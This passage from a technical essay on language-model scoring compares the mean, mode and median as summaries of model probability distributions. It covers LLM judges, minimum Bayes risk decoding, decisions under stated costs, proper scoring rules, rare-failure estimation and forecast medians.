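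The score's probabilities depend on everything the model has already written. Suppose half of a judge's possible explanations of a program mention a bug and lead to a score of 3, and the other half don't mention it and lead to 8. Before any explanation, the distribution has a mean of 5.5 and a wide spread. After one explanation, nearly all the probability is on either 3 or 8, so the mean is almost the same as the mode. The judge could have written an explanation that led to the other score, but the distribution no longer reflects that uncertainty. Sampling several explanations and averaging their scores would recover it, but would take more computation. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

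Better reasoning can outweigh the harm from the narrowing, so their results are not a general case against written reasoning. The smaller judges did much worse without it when they had to compare two answers directly. With the mean, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. In the TRACT experiments, where the model had trained on its own assessments, scores with a written assessment correlated slightly better than RAFT's scores without one.

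### Pooling the distributions of several judges

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, compared decoded scores with means for a newer set of small judges, on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, general helpfulness and translation. The mean, which they call the soft score, agreed better with human ratings than the decoded score in most runs. The best scoring scale was much less predictable, since each of the five they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

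They then trained a small program to combine the scores of six judges, and varied its inputs. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.263 with only the decoded scores (the modes), 0.310 with only the means, and 0.367 with both. The mean was the better single summary, but the mode added information because two distributions can have the same mean and different shapes. On a 3-point scale, a judge that puts all its probability on 2 and one that splits it evenly between 1 and 3 both have a mean of 2.

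The full JudgeMoE system therefore combines the whole distributions and takes a mean only at the end. On the original ten test conditions it reached 0.383, versus 0.304 for a pool that weighted all six judges equally. The best single judge in each condition averaged 0.341, and the difference from JudgeMoE was not statistically clear. After six more conditions were added, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge in 12 of the 16, and by an average of 0.039 across all of them. This is better evidence, although several of the conditions use the same data.

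Combining distributions can also work much worse than using a single judge. The pool multiplies the judges' probabilities, so if one judge gives the right score almost no probability, the pool can too, even when the other judges favor that score. On one translation test with a 5-point scale, the equally weighted pool had a correlation of 0.002, while the best single judge had 0.141.

### When the most probable text carries the wrong answer

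When an answer is longer than one token, a model's probability for it can be divided among many ways of writing it. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to the reply "Seven" and 0.15 to each of five sentences that give the answer as nine. The most probable answer is nine, with a total probability of 0.75, even though the most probable single reply is "Seven".

Greedy decoding may not find the most probable text. If the first word is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, greedy decoding takes A. If A has two equally likely continuations, each full text has a probability of 0.30. If B has a continuation with a probability of 0.9, that full text has a probability of 0.36, but greedy decoding never reaches it. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at each step, but it still searches for a probable text rather than a probable answer.

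Majority voting deals with the first problem because it counts answers regardless of their wording. In the example, about three quarters of the samples would have nine as their answer. Majority voting is the right method when a question has one correct answer and near misses get no credit. If the answer is a number scored by its distance from the true value, the median or mean of the same samples is a better choice.

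Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which includes regression-aware inference and majority voting as special cases with different losses, chooses the output with the lowest expected loss under the model's own distribution of outputs. In practice, the software draws a set of samples and picks the one with the lowest average loss when each of the others is treated as the truth. For translation, the loss might measure how far two sentences differ in meaning. The software then picks the translation closest on average to the others, even if the model gave some outlier a higher probability.

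### Answers that are sets, graphs or probabilities

The usual form of minimum Bayes risk decoding can only return an output the model has generated. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) remove this limit by converting each sample into a structure that suits the task and then computing the best structure directly.

Some questions have several correct answers, such as which oceans border the United States. The structure is then a set, and one natural loss, the Hamming loss, counts the answers wrongly included or left out. If an answer belongs in the set with probability p, including it has an expected loss of 1 − p and omitting it has an expected loss of p. The best set therefore contains every answer that appears in at least half of the samples, even if no single sample contains all of them.

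For a summary, the structure is a graph of statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the same rule keeps each statement that appears in at least half of the samples. For a translation, the structure is a point in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and the best point is the average of the samples, scaled back to unit length. When the model outputs probabilities for several outcomes, the best answer is the average of those probabilities across the samples.

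Tomov and colleagues tested four models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 20 samples per question. These are the results for the smallest Gemma model. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Task and loss | Beam search | Majority vote | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, one correct answer (share wrong) | 0.627 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Several correct answers (Hamming loss) | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.729 |
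| Translation (distance in meaning) | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.124 |
| Summary (Hamming loss on statements) | 2.176 | 2.069 | 1.603 |
| Stated probabilities (divergence from reference) | 10.330 | 10.545 | 7.940 |

On trivia questions, the new method brought no real gain for any of the four models. Under exact-match loss it is the same as a majority vote, and beam search usually finds the same answer. On the other tasks, the new method had the lowest loss for every model. Its improvement over other methods was largest when the samples disagreed most, as expected, since there is nothing to combine when the samples are identical.

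The gains are partly due to the scoring, because each row uses the loss that the method was designed to minimize. Other measures gave mixed results. For translation, a separate quality score called COMET barely changed, although it could only rate the sampled sentence nearest to the computed point. For summaries, scores for factual consistency with the source improved for all four models, but some other decoding method always had the highest F1 score, which balances missing statements against wrong ones. This is probably because the half-of-samples rule drops many correct statements that appear in only a few samples, and F1 penalizes those omissions more heavily.

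For example, if three samples answer the ocean question with Pacific, Atlantic and Indian, no ocean appears in half of them, so the best set under Hamming loss is empty. Tomov and colleagues present this as a useful way for a model to abstain. But if the correct answers are Pacific and Atlantic, the empty set omits both and has a loss of 2, while answering "Pacific" would have had a loss of 1. The rule selected the best set for the estimated probabilities, but those estimates were poor.

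### What a better summary can guarantee

All of these methods minimize the expected loss under the model's distribution, but the expected loss under the true distribution is what matters. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, we can bound how much two kinds of error can increase the true expected loss.

The first error comes from using a limited number of samples. If the estimated loss of every candidate is within e of its value under the model, the candidate with the lowest estimated loss is at most 2e worse than the best candidate under the model, because the estimates may understate the first candidate's loss by e and overstate the second's by e. With n samples, the standard error of each candidate's estimated loss is at most 1/(2√n). That is about 0.11 for 20 samples and 0.05 for 100, so drawing more samples can make this error as small as the compute budget allows.

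More samples don't reduce the second error, which comes from the model's distribution itself. Let d be the largest difference between the probability the model gives to any event and the event's true probability. Replacing the model's distribution with the true one changes the expected loss of any report by at most d. By the same reasoning, the report that is best under the model's distribution is at most 2d worse than the truly best one, a guarantee that is useless if d is large.

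In that case the mean can even do worse than the mode. Suppose that customers who write reviews like the keyboard one give 1 star 10% of the time, 3 stars 20% of the time and 5 stars 70% of the time. The true mean is 4.2. Under this distribution, the model's mean of 3.2 has an expected squared loss of 2.76, while its mode of 5 has a loss of 2.40. The mode does better only because the model's error happens to lower the estimate while choosing the mode raises it, so the two errors partly cancel. A user who looked at the record alone could easily conclude that the mode was the better rule.

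The expected loss of the best report also measures the model's uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues prove that when a question has a single correct answer, this lowest expected loss can't exceed the average loss between the correct answer and the model's samples. A high value therefore shows that the samples are, on average, far from the truth. The samples can also be far from the truth when the value is low, since a model that gives the same wrong name 20 times has an expected loss of zero.

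### Asking for several estimates

One cheap response to a biased estimate is to ask for several and average them, perhaps with differently worded prompts. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are shared. If m estimates have errors that average zero, with the same variance s² and a correlation of r between every pair, the variance of their average is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/m).

The second term shrinks as m grows, but the first doesn't. Liu and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of their six judges. By this formula, averaging six such judges would reduce the error variance by about 19%, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it by 22%. The formula also assumes that the errors average zero. If every estimate is too low by the same amount, the average will be too low by that amount.

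Those six models were all different, and estimates from a single model are likely to have even more in common. A small trial in the same study supports this. It started with two judges and added four copies of them, each given a detailed rubric or an instruction to be critical. The average correlation between errors rose from 0.80 to 0.85, and the combined system's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.405 to 0.388. Rewording the prompt added little independent evidence, though the size of the drop may not mean much because the trial covered only three datasets and two scales.

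### Near-tied modes

A small change in the probabilities can also move the mode a long way. In the keyboard example, moving 0.06 of probability from 5 stars to 1 star gives 0.36 for 1 star, 0.30 for 3 stars and 0.34 for 5 stars. The mode drops from 5 to 1, while the mean only moves from 3.2 to 2.96 and the median stays at 3. On a scale with fixed ends, moving a probability of x changes the mean by at most x times the length of the scale, here 0.06 × 4 = 0.24, but no such limit applies to the mode. In Kim and Kang's experiments, changing only the text before an answer moved its token score by far more than 0.06, which suggests that such shifts are easy to cause by accident.

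The median is safer than the mode in this example, but a small change in probability can still move it a long way. If 1 star has a probability of 0.51 and 5 stars has 0.49, moving 0.02 from 1 star to 5 stars changes the median from 1 to 5. A jump like this requires a gap in the distribution at exactly the halfway point, whereas the mode can jump whenever the two most probable values have similar probabilities, however much probability lies between them.

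Whether a flip matters depends on the loss. Under exact-match scoring, reporting 5, which has probability 0.34, instead of the value with probability 0.36 lowers the chance of being right by only 0.02. But the flip matters a great deal to someone who uses the number as a rating, or who compares this month's rating with last month's and sees a fall of four stars.

Majority votes have the same weakness and add sampling noise. At those probabilities, 5 stars would get more votes than 1 star about 40% of the time with 100 samples, and about 22% of the time even with 1,000. The average of the same 100 samples would usually fall within about 0.3 stars of 2.96. A system that has to report a mode could also report the runner-up when the vote is close.

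## Whether scoring and stakes change what a language model reports

Regression-aware inference and similar methods change the summary after the model has answered. An operator can also state in the prompt how bad each kind of error would be, and a developer can train a model on a score that rewards some answers more than others. Either step can change the model's output in two ways. The model may choose a different action based on the same probability, as a rational decision-maker would. Or it may state a different probability even though the evidence hasn't changed. This second change, called belief distortion, is an error because the harm from missing an intruder has no bearing on whether an intruder is there.

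### The probability at which to act

Suppose a university adviser must decide whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If the probability of dropping out is p, offering support has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − p) and holding back has an expected cost of 1,000 × p. These are equal when

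p = 100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.091,

so the adviser should offer support whenever the probability is above 0.091. At a probability of 0.30, support has an expected cost of 70 and holding back 300. At 0.05 the costs are 95 and 50, and the adviser should hold back.

In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. This is the quantile rule applied to a quantity that can only be 0 or 1. Swapping the two costs raises the threshold to 0.909, so an adviser who puts the probability at 0.30 should then not raise the alarm. The swap should not change the adviser's estimate of the probability.

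A decision can look reasonable even when it rests on a distorted belief. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.05 from the evidence alone, but states 0.25 after seeing the stakes, and offers support. Offering support is consistent with 0.25, so comparing the action with that probability reveals no error. The error shows only when 0.25 is compared with the original 0.05.

### An experiment that adds payoffs to the same evidence

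The adviser's costs come from *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, in which Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured the two errors separately. They turned ten rows from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects from loan applications to machine failures, into short prose descriptions. Each of the 200 cases had an event that might or might not happen.

They first asked each model for the probability of the event five times, with no mention of actions or payoffs, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence with a decision to make, and asked for a probability and an action together. They used five pairs of costs:

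| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.091 |

They also described each decision in eight ways, for example as an insurance purchase, a bet, or a choice between a flat fee and a payment that depends on the event. The prompts never stated the threshold. With two repetitions, each model answered 16,000 decision prompts in each prompting style.

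A model's answers vary from one sample to the next, so the two probabilities would differ a little even without any distortion. Let s be the standard deviation of a single answer to the decision prompt, and r that of a single answer to the evidence-only prompt. The average of five answers has a variance of r²/5. If the errors are roughly normal, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of

√(2/π) × √(s² + r²/5).

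For example, when s and r are both 0.10, the noise is about 0.087. Yamin and colleagues removed it by subtracting its square from the square of the measured gap and taking the square root, so a measured gap of 0.20 would become √(0.20² − 0.087²), or 0.18. They treat the noise level as a reference point and don't claim that the subtraction recovers the true distortion.

The six models were small open models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. When they answered directly, adding payoffs moved their stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond the noise. With written reasoning or a worked example in the prompt, the shift was 0.10 to 0.27. These shifts are large when the threshold may be only 0.091.

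The models also applied the costs badly. Between a quarter and a half of each model's direct decisions contradicted the probability it stated in the same reply, and larger models did little better. Written reasoning cut this error rate to between 5% and 8% for the three strongest models, but the weaker ones still got 15% to 50% of their decisions wrong.

The distortion figures average absolute changes, so they don't show whether a model raises its probability for an event when missing that event is the costlier error. They also pool all five pairs of costs, including the equal pair. Any decision problem in the prompt might shift the models' probabilities, whichever error costs more. Comparing the same case at cost ratios of 10 to 1 and 1 to 10 would help separate these explanations, and the researchers say they will release the outputs needed for this.

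### What fine-tuning repaired

Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on examples that paired its own evidence-only probability with the action that probability implied. Because they never used the true outcomes as targets, the training taught consistency rather than accuracy. A model that was badly wrong about student dropout would have learned to make the same errors whatever the stakes.

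Training on short answers reduced the excess distortion from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12. To test whether this reduction generalized, the researchers kept five datasets out of training and left two of the eight ways of describing the decision out of each training run.

On unfamiliar subjects, the models applied the decision rule about as well as on familiar ones, with error rates within 3 percentage points for five of the six, but their belief distortion was two to three times as large. With unfamiliar descriptions, decision errors increased, while distortion rose by at most 0.02. The models that gave short answers still got 16% to 43% of decisions wrong when training had included no description of a similar type. A developer who tested only new subjects would probably conclude that the models had mastered the decision rule.

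Training with written reasoning produced the most consistent decisions. After it, the three strongest models made errors on fewer than 2% of familiar types of description. This training helped less where ordinary prompting already worked. On types of description absent from training, three of the six models did worse than their untrained versions did when prompted to reason.

The experiment also covered the common case in which nobody states the costs. The researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how long an intervention takes, and asked the models whether the prompt gave enough information to decide. Half of the prompts did, so a model that always answered "enough information" would have been right 50% of the time. The untrained models, answering directly, were right only 11% to 43% of the time. After training on short answers, accuracy was 85% for the smallest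 Gemma model and at least 93% for the others.

### Larger models under an announced score or cost

In earlier work, part of the same group tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) told the models that their score would be the squared difference between the probability they stated and the outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so it gives a model no reason to depart from its original probability. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead put the costs of a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferred decision in the prompt.

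The table gives the spread of repeated answers to the ordinary prompt, then the typical change (root mean square) after each addition.

| Model | Spread of repeated answers | Change with squared-error score | Change with error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

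Two independent answers to the same prompt differ by about 1.4 times their spread, which is 0.13 to 0.16 here. By that standard, neither addition moved GPT-5's probabilities more than chance would. The costs moved DeepSeek's somewhat more than chance would, and both additions moved Llama's much more. Belief distortion is therefore not universal, at least by this crude measure, which again doesn't show which way the probabilities moved.

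Some scores reward a false report, so a changed probability isn't always a sign of distortion. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The median outcome minimizes the expected penalty, and for an event to which the model assigns a probability of 0.60, the median is 1. A model told to minimize that penalty should therefore report a probability of 1. Anyone who wants to know the probability the model actually assigns should announce a proper scoring rule or no rule.

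A model's stated probability can be stable and still leave out some of what the model has worked out about a patient. If it left nothing out, learning the model's decision as well would not help anyone predict the true diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues found that the decision carried extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though usually a modest amount. Adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama.

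### Inferring the costs from the choices

The threshold rule can also be used to infer from a model's choices how it weighs different errors. A model that diagnoses a disease at a probability of 0.20 but not at 0.10 behaves as though a missed case were between four and nine times as bad as a false alarm. Real choices don't always fit a single threshold, so Yamin and colleagues assumed that a model usually, but not always, picks the action with the lowest expected loss. They then found the loss ratios that made its actual choices most probable.

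The models' stated priorities were a poor guide to their decisions. The ratios they gave when asked in general terms predicted only 24% to 58% of their decisions, while the inferred ratios predicted 61% to 82%. This comparison favours the inferred ratios, because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions. Putting costs in the prompt usually moved the inferred ratios in the requested direction, but they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

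When the prompt included a probability, the models also deferred less often, as though the cost of deferring had risen. Beliefs and costs are separate in the theory, but a prompt meant to change one can also change the other.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used the same approach with newer models on emergency triage. They followed up a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recommended emergency care for only 48% of clear emergencies. GPT-5-mini was listed in the service's documentation as its underlying model. GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities ranked the cases well, so much of the problem seemed to be how readily the service referred people. When the prompt weighted a missed emergency five or ten times as heavily as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini handled correctly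 rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

Other models varied in how well they adjusted to penalty ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed the ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted their answers in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini hardly changed its answers without reasoning.

These results concern the actions models recommended. The researchers asked for probabilities only in prompts that didn't say how bad each error was, then used those probabilities to interpret every decision. Suppose a model puts the chance of an emergency at 0.08, then recommends emergency care when the prompt says a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The triage data can't show whether the model treated a missed emergency as at least 11.5 times as bad, or whether mentioning the stakes raised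 its probability above 0.091.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Test scores also set stakes, and developers consider them when choosing and training models. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. In the intruder example, answering "0" has an expected score of 0.40 and even "3" has 0.10, so any plausible guess scores better on average than abstaining.

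*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proves that some guess always has a better chance of being accepted than abstaining, however little the model knows, provided that the list of possible answers is finite and the grader gives abstentions no credit. The model may be unsure which answers the grader will accept, but every possible grader accepts at least one answer that isn't an abstention. The chances of acceptance, added up over all N possible answers, must therefore come to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance of 1/N or better, and abstaining has none.

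Many influential tests are graded this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. Kalai and colleagues add that language models often do the grading and sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which further encourages elaborate guesses.

This argument doesn't imply that a model will misstate its confidence. It could answer "0", add that it is only 40% sure, and get the same grade. But that also means the grade gives it no incentive to state its confidence accurately, and human raters, whose preferences also shape training, often favour confident answers.

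### A penalty changes whether to answer

Suppose a wrong answer now loses L points, a right one still earns 1, and an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability p has an expected score of

p − L × (1 − p) = (1 + L) × p − L.

The expected score for answering is positive when p is above L/(1 + L), so the model should answer only if its confidence is higher than that. A penalty of 1 requires more than 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 requires more than 90%.

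| Penalty | Confidence needed | Expected score of "0" | Expected score of "10" | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.40 | 0.20 | "0" |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.10 | −0.20 | "0" |
| 1 | 50% | −0.20 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −5.00 | −7.00 | Abstain |

For any fixed penalty L, an answer's expected score rises with its probability p, so the most probable answer always has the highest expected score. The penalty only determines whether the model should give that answer or abstain. An operator who raises it will get more abstentions, but not more cautious numbers.

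The ranking changes if the penalty depends on the direction of the error. If an answer that is too low loses 3 points and one that is too high loses 1, "0" has an expected score of −1.40 and "10" has −0.60, the best of the five. A model that has to give a number should then say 10.

Models respond weakly even to the simple penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes RiskEval, a test in which the prompt states a penalty from 0 to 100 for wrong answers and the model gives its confidence with each answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 100, answering is worthwhile only above about 99% confidence. The models mostly kept answering at high penalties and lost many points, although their stated confidence was often good enough to support a much better policy. Software could apply such a policy by withholding any answer whose stated confidence is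 below L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty.

### Training with a proper scoring rule

Developers can instead reward accurate confidence during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason, answer and then state a confidence. Their reward adds a Brier score, which is the squared-error score for probabilities, to the usual mark for a correct answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward in its simplest form is

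c − (q − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its slope as q increases is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The reward therefore favours giving the most probable answer with an honest confidence. In the intruder example, the expected reward is 0.16 for "0, 40% sure", 0.04 for "10, 20% sure" and −0.20 for "0, 100% sure".

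The reward needs both parts. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by answering "7 machines, 0% sure", since 7 is impossible. A proper scoring rule makes it best to report honest confidence in an answer, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is worth giving. The choice of rule also matters. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, imposes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. Subtracting this penalty from the mark for correctness gives "0, 40% sure" an expected reward of about −0.27, while "7 machines, 0% sure" still earns 0.

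Damani and colleagues report that their method improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas training on correctness alone often worsened calibration and increased wrong answers on other kinds of question. They also used the model's stated confidence in each answer to weight the answers when combining several samples.

The method covers only the confidence in a single answer. A monitoring system trained this way could report "0, 40% sure" with perfect calibration and never mention the 0.20 probability of ten machines. To reward the system for reporting that probability, a developer would have to score the whole table of probabilities.

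### When one direction of error costs more

In these experiments, language models gave the probability of a yes-or-no event, chose among a few actions, or gave an answer that was right or wrong. None of the experiments had them estimate a quantity, such as a number of machines, while varying the relative costs of overestimating and underestimating it. The closest evidence comes from Yamin and colleagues, who compared probabilities stated with and without error costs and reported the size of the changes but not their direction.

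A direct test would ask a model for one number and, in a separate conversation, for its probabilities, describing the consequences of errors the same way in both. In the intruder example, the number should rise from 0 to 10 as underestimates become more harmful, while the table of probabilities should stay the same. If the table gave more probability to ten machines as underestimates became more harmful, that would be belief distortion.

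A system that did both would count the cost twice. When an underestimate costs three times as much per machine as an overestimate, the best report is 3. If mentioning that cost also raised the stated probability of ten machines from 0.20 to 0.30, with the other probabilities scaled down in proportion, the same rule would give 10.

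## Single figures in published risk estimates

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have a single number for how often it fails dangerously. The true failure rate is uncertain, and the spread of possible rates is usually lopsided, so the mode, median and mean can be far apart. Only the mean gives the right answer to one common question.

### The chance that the next run fails

Suppose that testing leaves a 90% probability that an agent deletes a customer's files once in a million runs, and a 10% probability that it does so once in a thousand. The chance that it deletes the files on its next run is

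0.90 × 0.000001 + 0.10 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. If a given rate is the true one, it is also the chance of failure on the next run. The overall chance is therefore the posterior mean of the rate. The mode and the median are both one in a million, about 100 times too low. They can also be too high. If the lower rate had a probability of 40% and the higher one 60%, both would be one in a thousand, while the chance of failure would be 0.0006. In the earlier lognormal example of an uncertain failure rate, the mean was about 400 times the mode.

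This chance of failure follows from the rules of probability alone, without a loss function. Losses matter only when someone decides what to do about the risk. The result assumes that the next run happens under the conditions the posterior describes.

The gap between the most probable value and the mean is easy to overlook when a test finds no failures. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, and every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally probable beforehand. The posterior density at a rate θ is proportional to (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the most probable rate is zero. The median is about one in 1,440 and the mean is one in 1,002. The mean depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone with good reason to expect a very low rate would get a lower mean, but it would still be above zero unless they had ruled out failure from the start.

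The mean also gives the expected number of failures over many runs, but not the chance of at least one. Over another 10,000 runs, this agent would fail about 10 times on average. Treating the mean as the known rate gives a 99.995% chance of at least one failure, but the correct figure is

1 − E[(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰] = 10,000 / 11,001 ≈ 0.91.

All the runs share the same unknown rate, so there is a fair chance that the rate is very low and every run is safe. An operator who can't accept even one failure therefore needs the whole distribution of possible rates.

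### Failures too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) describe the problem of estimating failure rates too low for ordinary testing to measure. A test of n samples will almost always find no failures if the failure rate is far below 1/n, whether that rate is one in 10 billion or a billion times lower. Such failures can still matter because a deployed model may process far more inputs than it did in training, and attackers may look for inputs that cause them.

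In their experiments, Wu and Hilton counted it as a "failure" when a model's top choice for the next token was one particular target, a harmless substitute for a real failure. They tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random text, such as Python code or hexadecimal characters. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true failure rates, and chose targets with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

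Two of Wu and Hilton's methods search for inputs that produce the target, then correct for having searched where such inputs are common. These methods did best in their comparison, but they often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero. An estimate of zero would have received an infinite score, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true rates, which nobody estimating a real failure rate would have.

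### Two estimators and an adjustable score

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same test but scored the unadjusted outputs. Both leading estimators use the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token.

- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)**, one of Wu and Hilton's methods, records the activations from about 65,000 random inputs and splits each set into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about four billion artificial combinations, and finds the share that would produce the target. This treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated, and in practice the estimates tend to be too high.
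- **Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS)**, the new method, turns one rare event into a chain of common ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target. It copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, moves them around at random without letting any fall below the level just reached, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the survival shares, so reaching one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

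GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. Its estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they vary more from target to target, and some are far too low.

The new score is a Bregman loss with a setting, α, that controls how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate. If q is the true rate and p the estimate, the loss is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from t = q to t = p,

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu then multiply by q^(α − 2), so that being wrong by a factor of ten costs about the same for a common failure as for a rare one. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is too low by some factor costs the same as one that is too high by that factor. At α = 2 the score is almost identical to Wu and Hilton's. Leaving out ε, the losses are:

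| Error in the estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 10 times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59.3 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59.3 | 992 |

Changing α reversed the ranking of the two estimators. These are their average losses over the eight kinds of text, which are comparable only within the same value of α:

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
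|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | **17.3** | **7.9** | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | **50.8** | **2,017** | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | **27.6** | **857** | 4,547 |

The averages exaggerate the reversal, since hexadecimal text alone accounts for over 90% of GA-AMLS's loss on the two-layer model at α = 2. But the reversal also appears in the detailed results. GA-AMLS had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and text at α = 1.5, and QLD had the lower loss in all 24 at α = 2.

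The lead of GA-AMLS at α = 1.5 is the less certain result. Even in 4.3 billion samples, a one-in-a-billion event appears only about four times, so the "true" rate for such a target has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest examples, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model.

### Why the estimator that errs upwards wins

At both settings the loss is zero only when the estimate equals the true rate, so someone who knows the rate can't lower the loss by exaggerating it. QLD performs better at α = 2 because both estimators make errors, and a few severe underestimates add more to the loss than many moderate overestimates.

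At α = 1.5, an estimator that is ten times too low half the time and ten times too high the other half has an average loss of 2.96, the same as one that is always ten times too high. At α = 2, the first estimator's average loss rises to 4.05 and the second's falls to 1.40. An accurate estimator would have a lower average loss than either of them at both settings.

Someone who knew how the first estimator errs could improve on it. If it returns x and there is no other information, the true rate is equally likely to be x/10 or 10x, so the posterior mean is 5.05x. This is the chance that the next run fails, though it may look like an estimate with a safety margin added. Reporting 5.05x lowers the average loss at α = 2 from 4.05 to 1.62, the lowest possible with that information.

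The second estimator's error is even easier to correct, since dividing every estimate by ten makes it perfect. Comparing unadjusted outputs therefore doesn't show which estimator carries more information about the true rate. A developer could look for a correction using more common failures, which ordinary sampling can measure, but that correction might not work for rarer ones. QLD's overestimates, for example, get worse as the target gets rarer.

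The multiplier q^(α − 2) complicates the choice of α. Parulekar and Liu point out that it doesn't depend on the estimate, so the true rate still has the lowest loss. However, an estimator is normally uncertain about the true rate, and Gneiting's theorem on weighted losses implies that a weight that depends on the true rate then changes the best report. At α = 2 the multiplier is 1 and the best report is the posterior mean. At α = 1.5 it gives more weight to low rates, and the best report in the example is x, about a fifth of the chance of failure.

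An optional "rarity premium", which gives extra weight to the rarest failures, can move the report further in the wrong direction. One suggested setting for testing the extreme tail allows α = 2 with a premium that divides each loss by q. The best report in the example is then about 0.2x, roughly 1/25 of the chance of failure. A developer who wants the report to equal that chance needs settings at which the weights cancel out.

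So far, these experiments provide more evidence about scoring than about dangerous behaviour. The models were tiny and each event was a single token, whereas a harmful action by an agent usually takes many steps. Parulekar and Liu treat safety applications as a motivation for the work, not as an established result.

### A headline median for an epidemic

In the rare-failure experiments, a distribution was hard to get. *Metaculus and medians* describes a forecast whose distribution was public but whose headline figure left out most of the risk. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked how many people would catch monkeypox in 2022. It combined 817 predictions from 203 users into one distribution and displayed the median, about 248,000 infections, as the "community prediction". The distribution's mean was about 1,729,000. For deaths, the median was 541 and the mean about 2,316.

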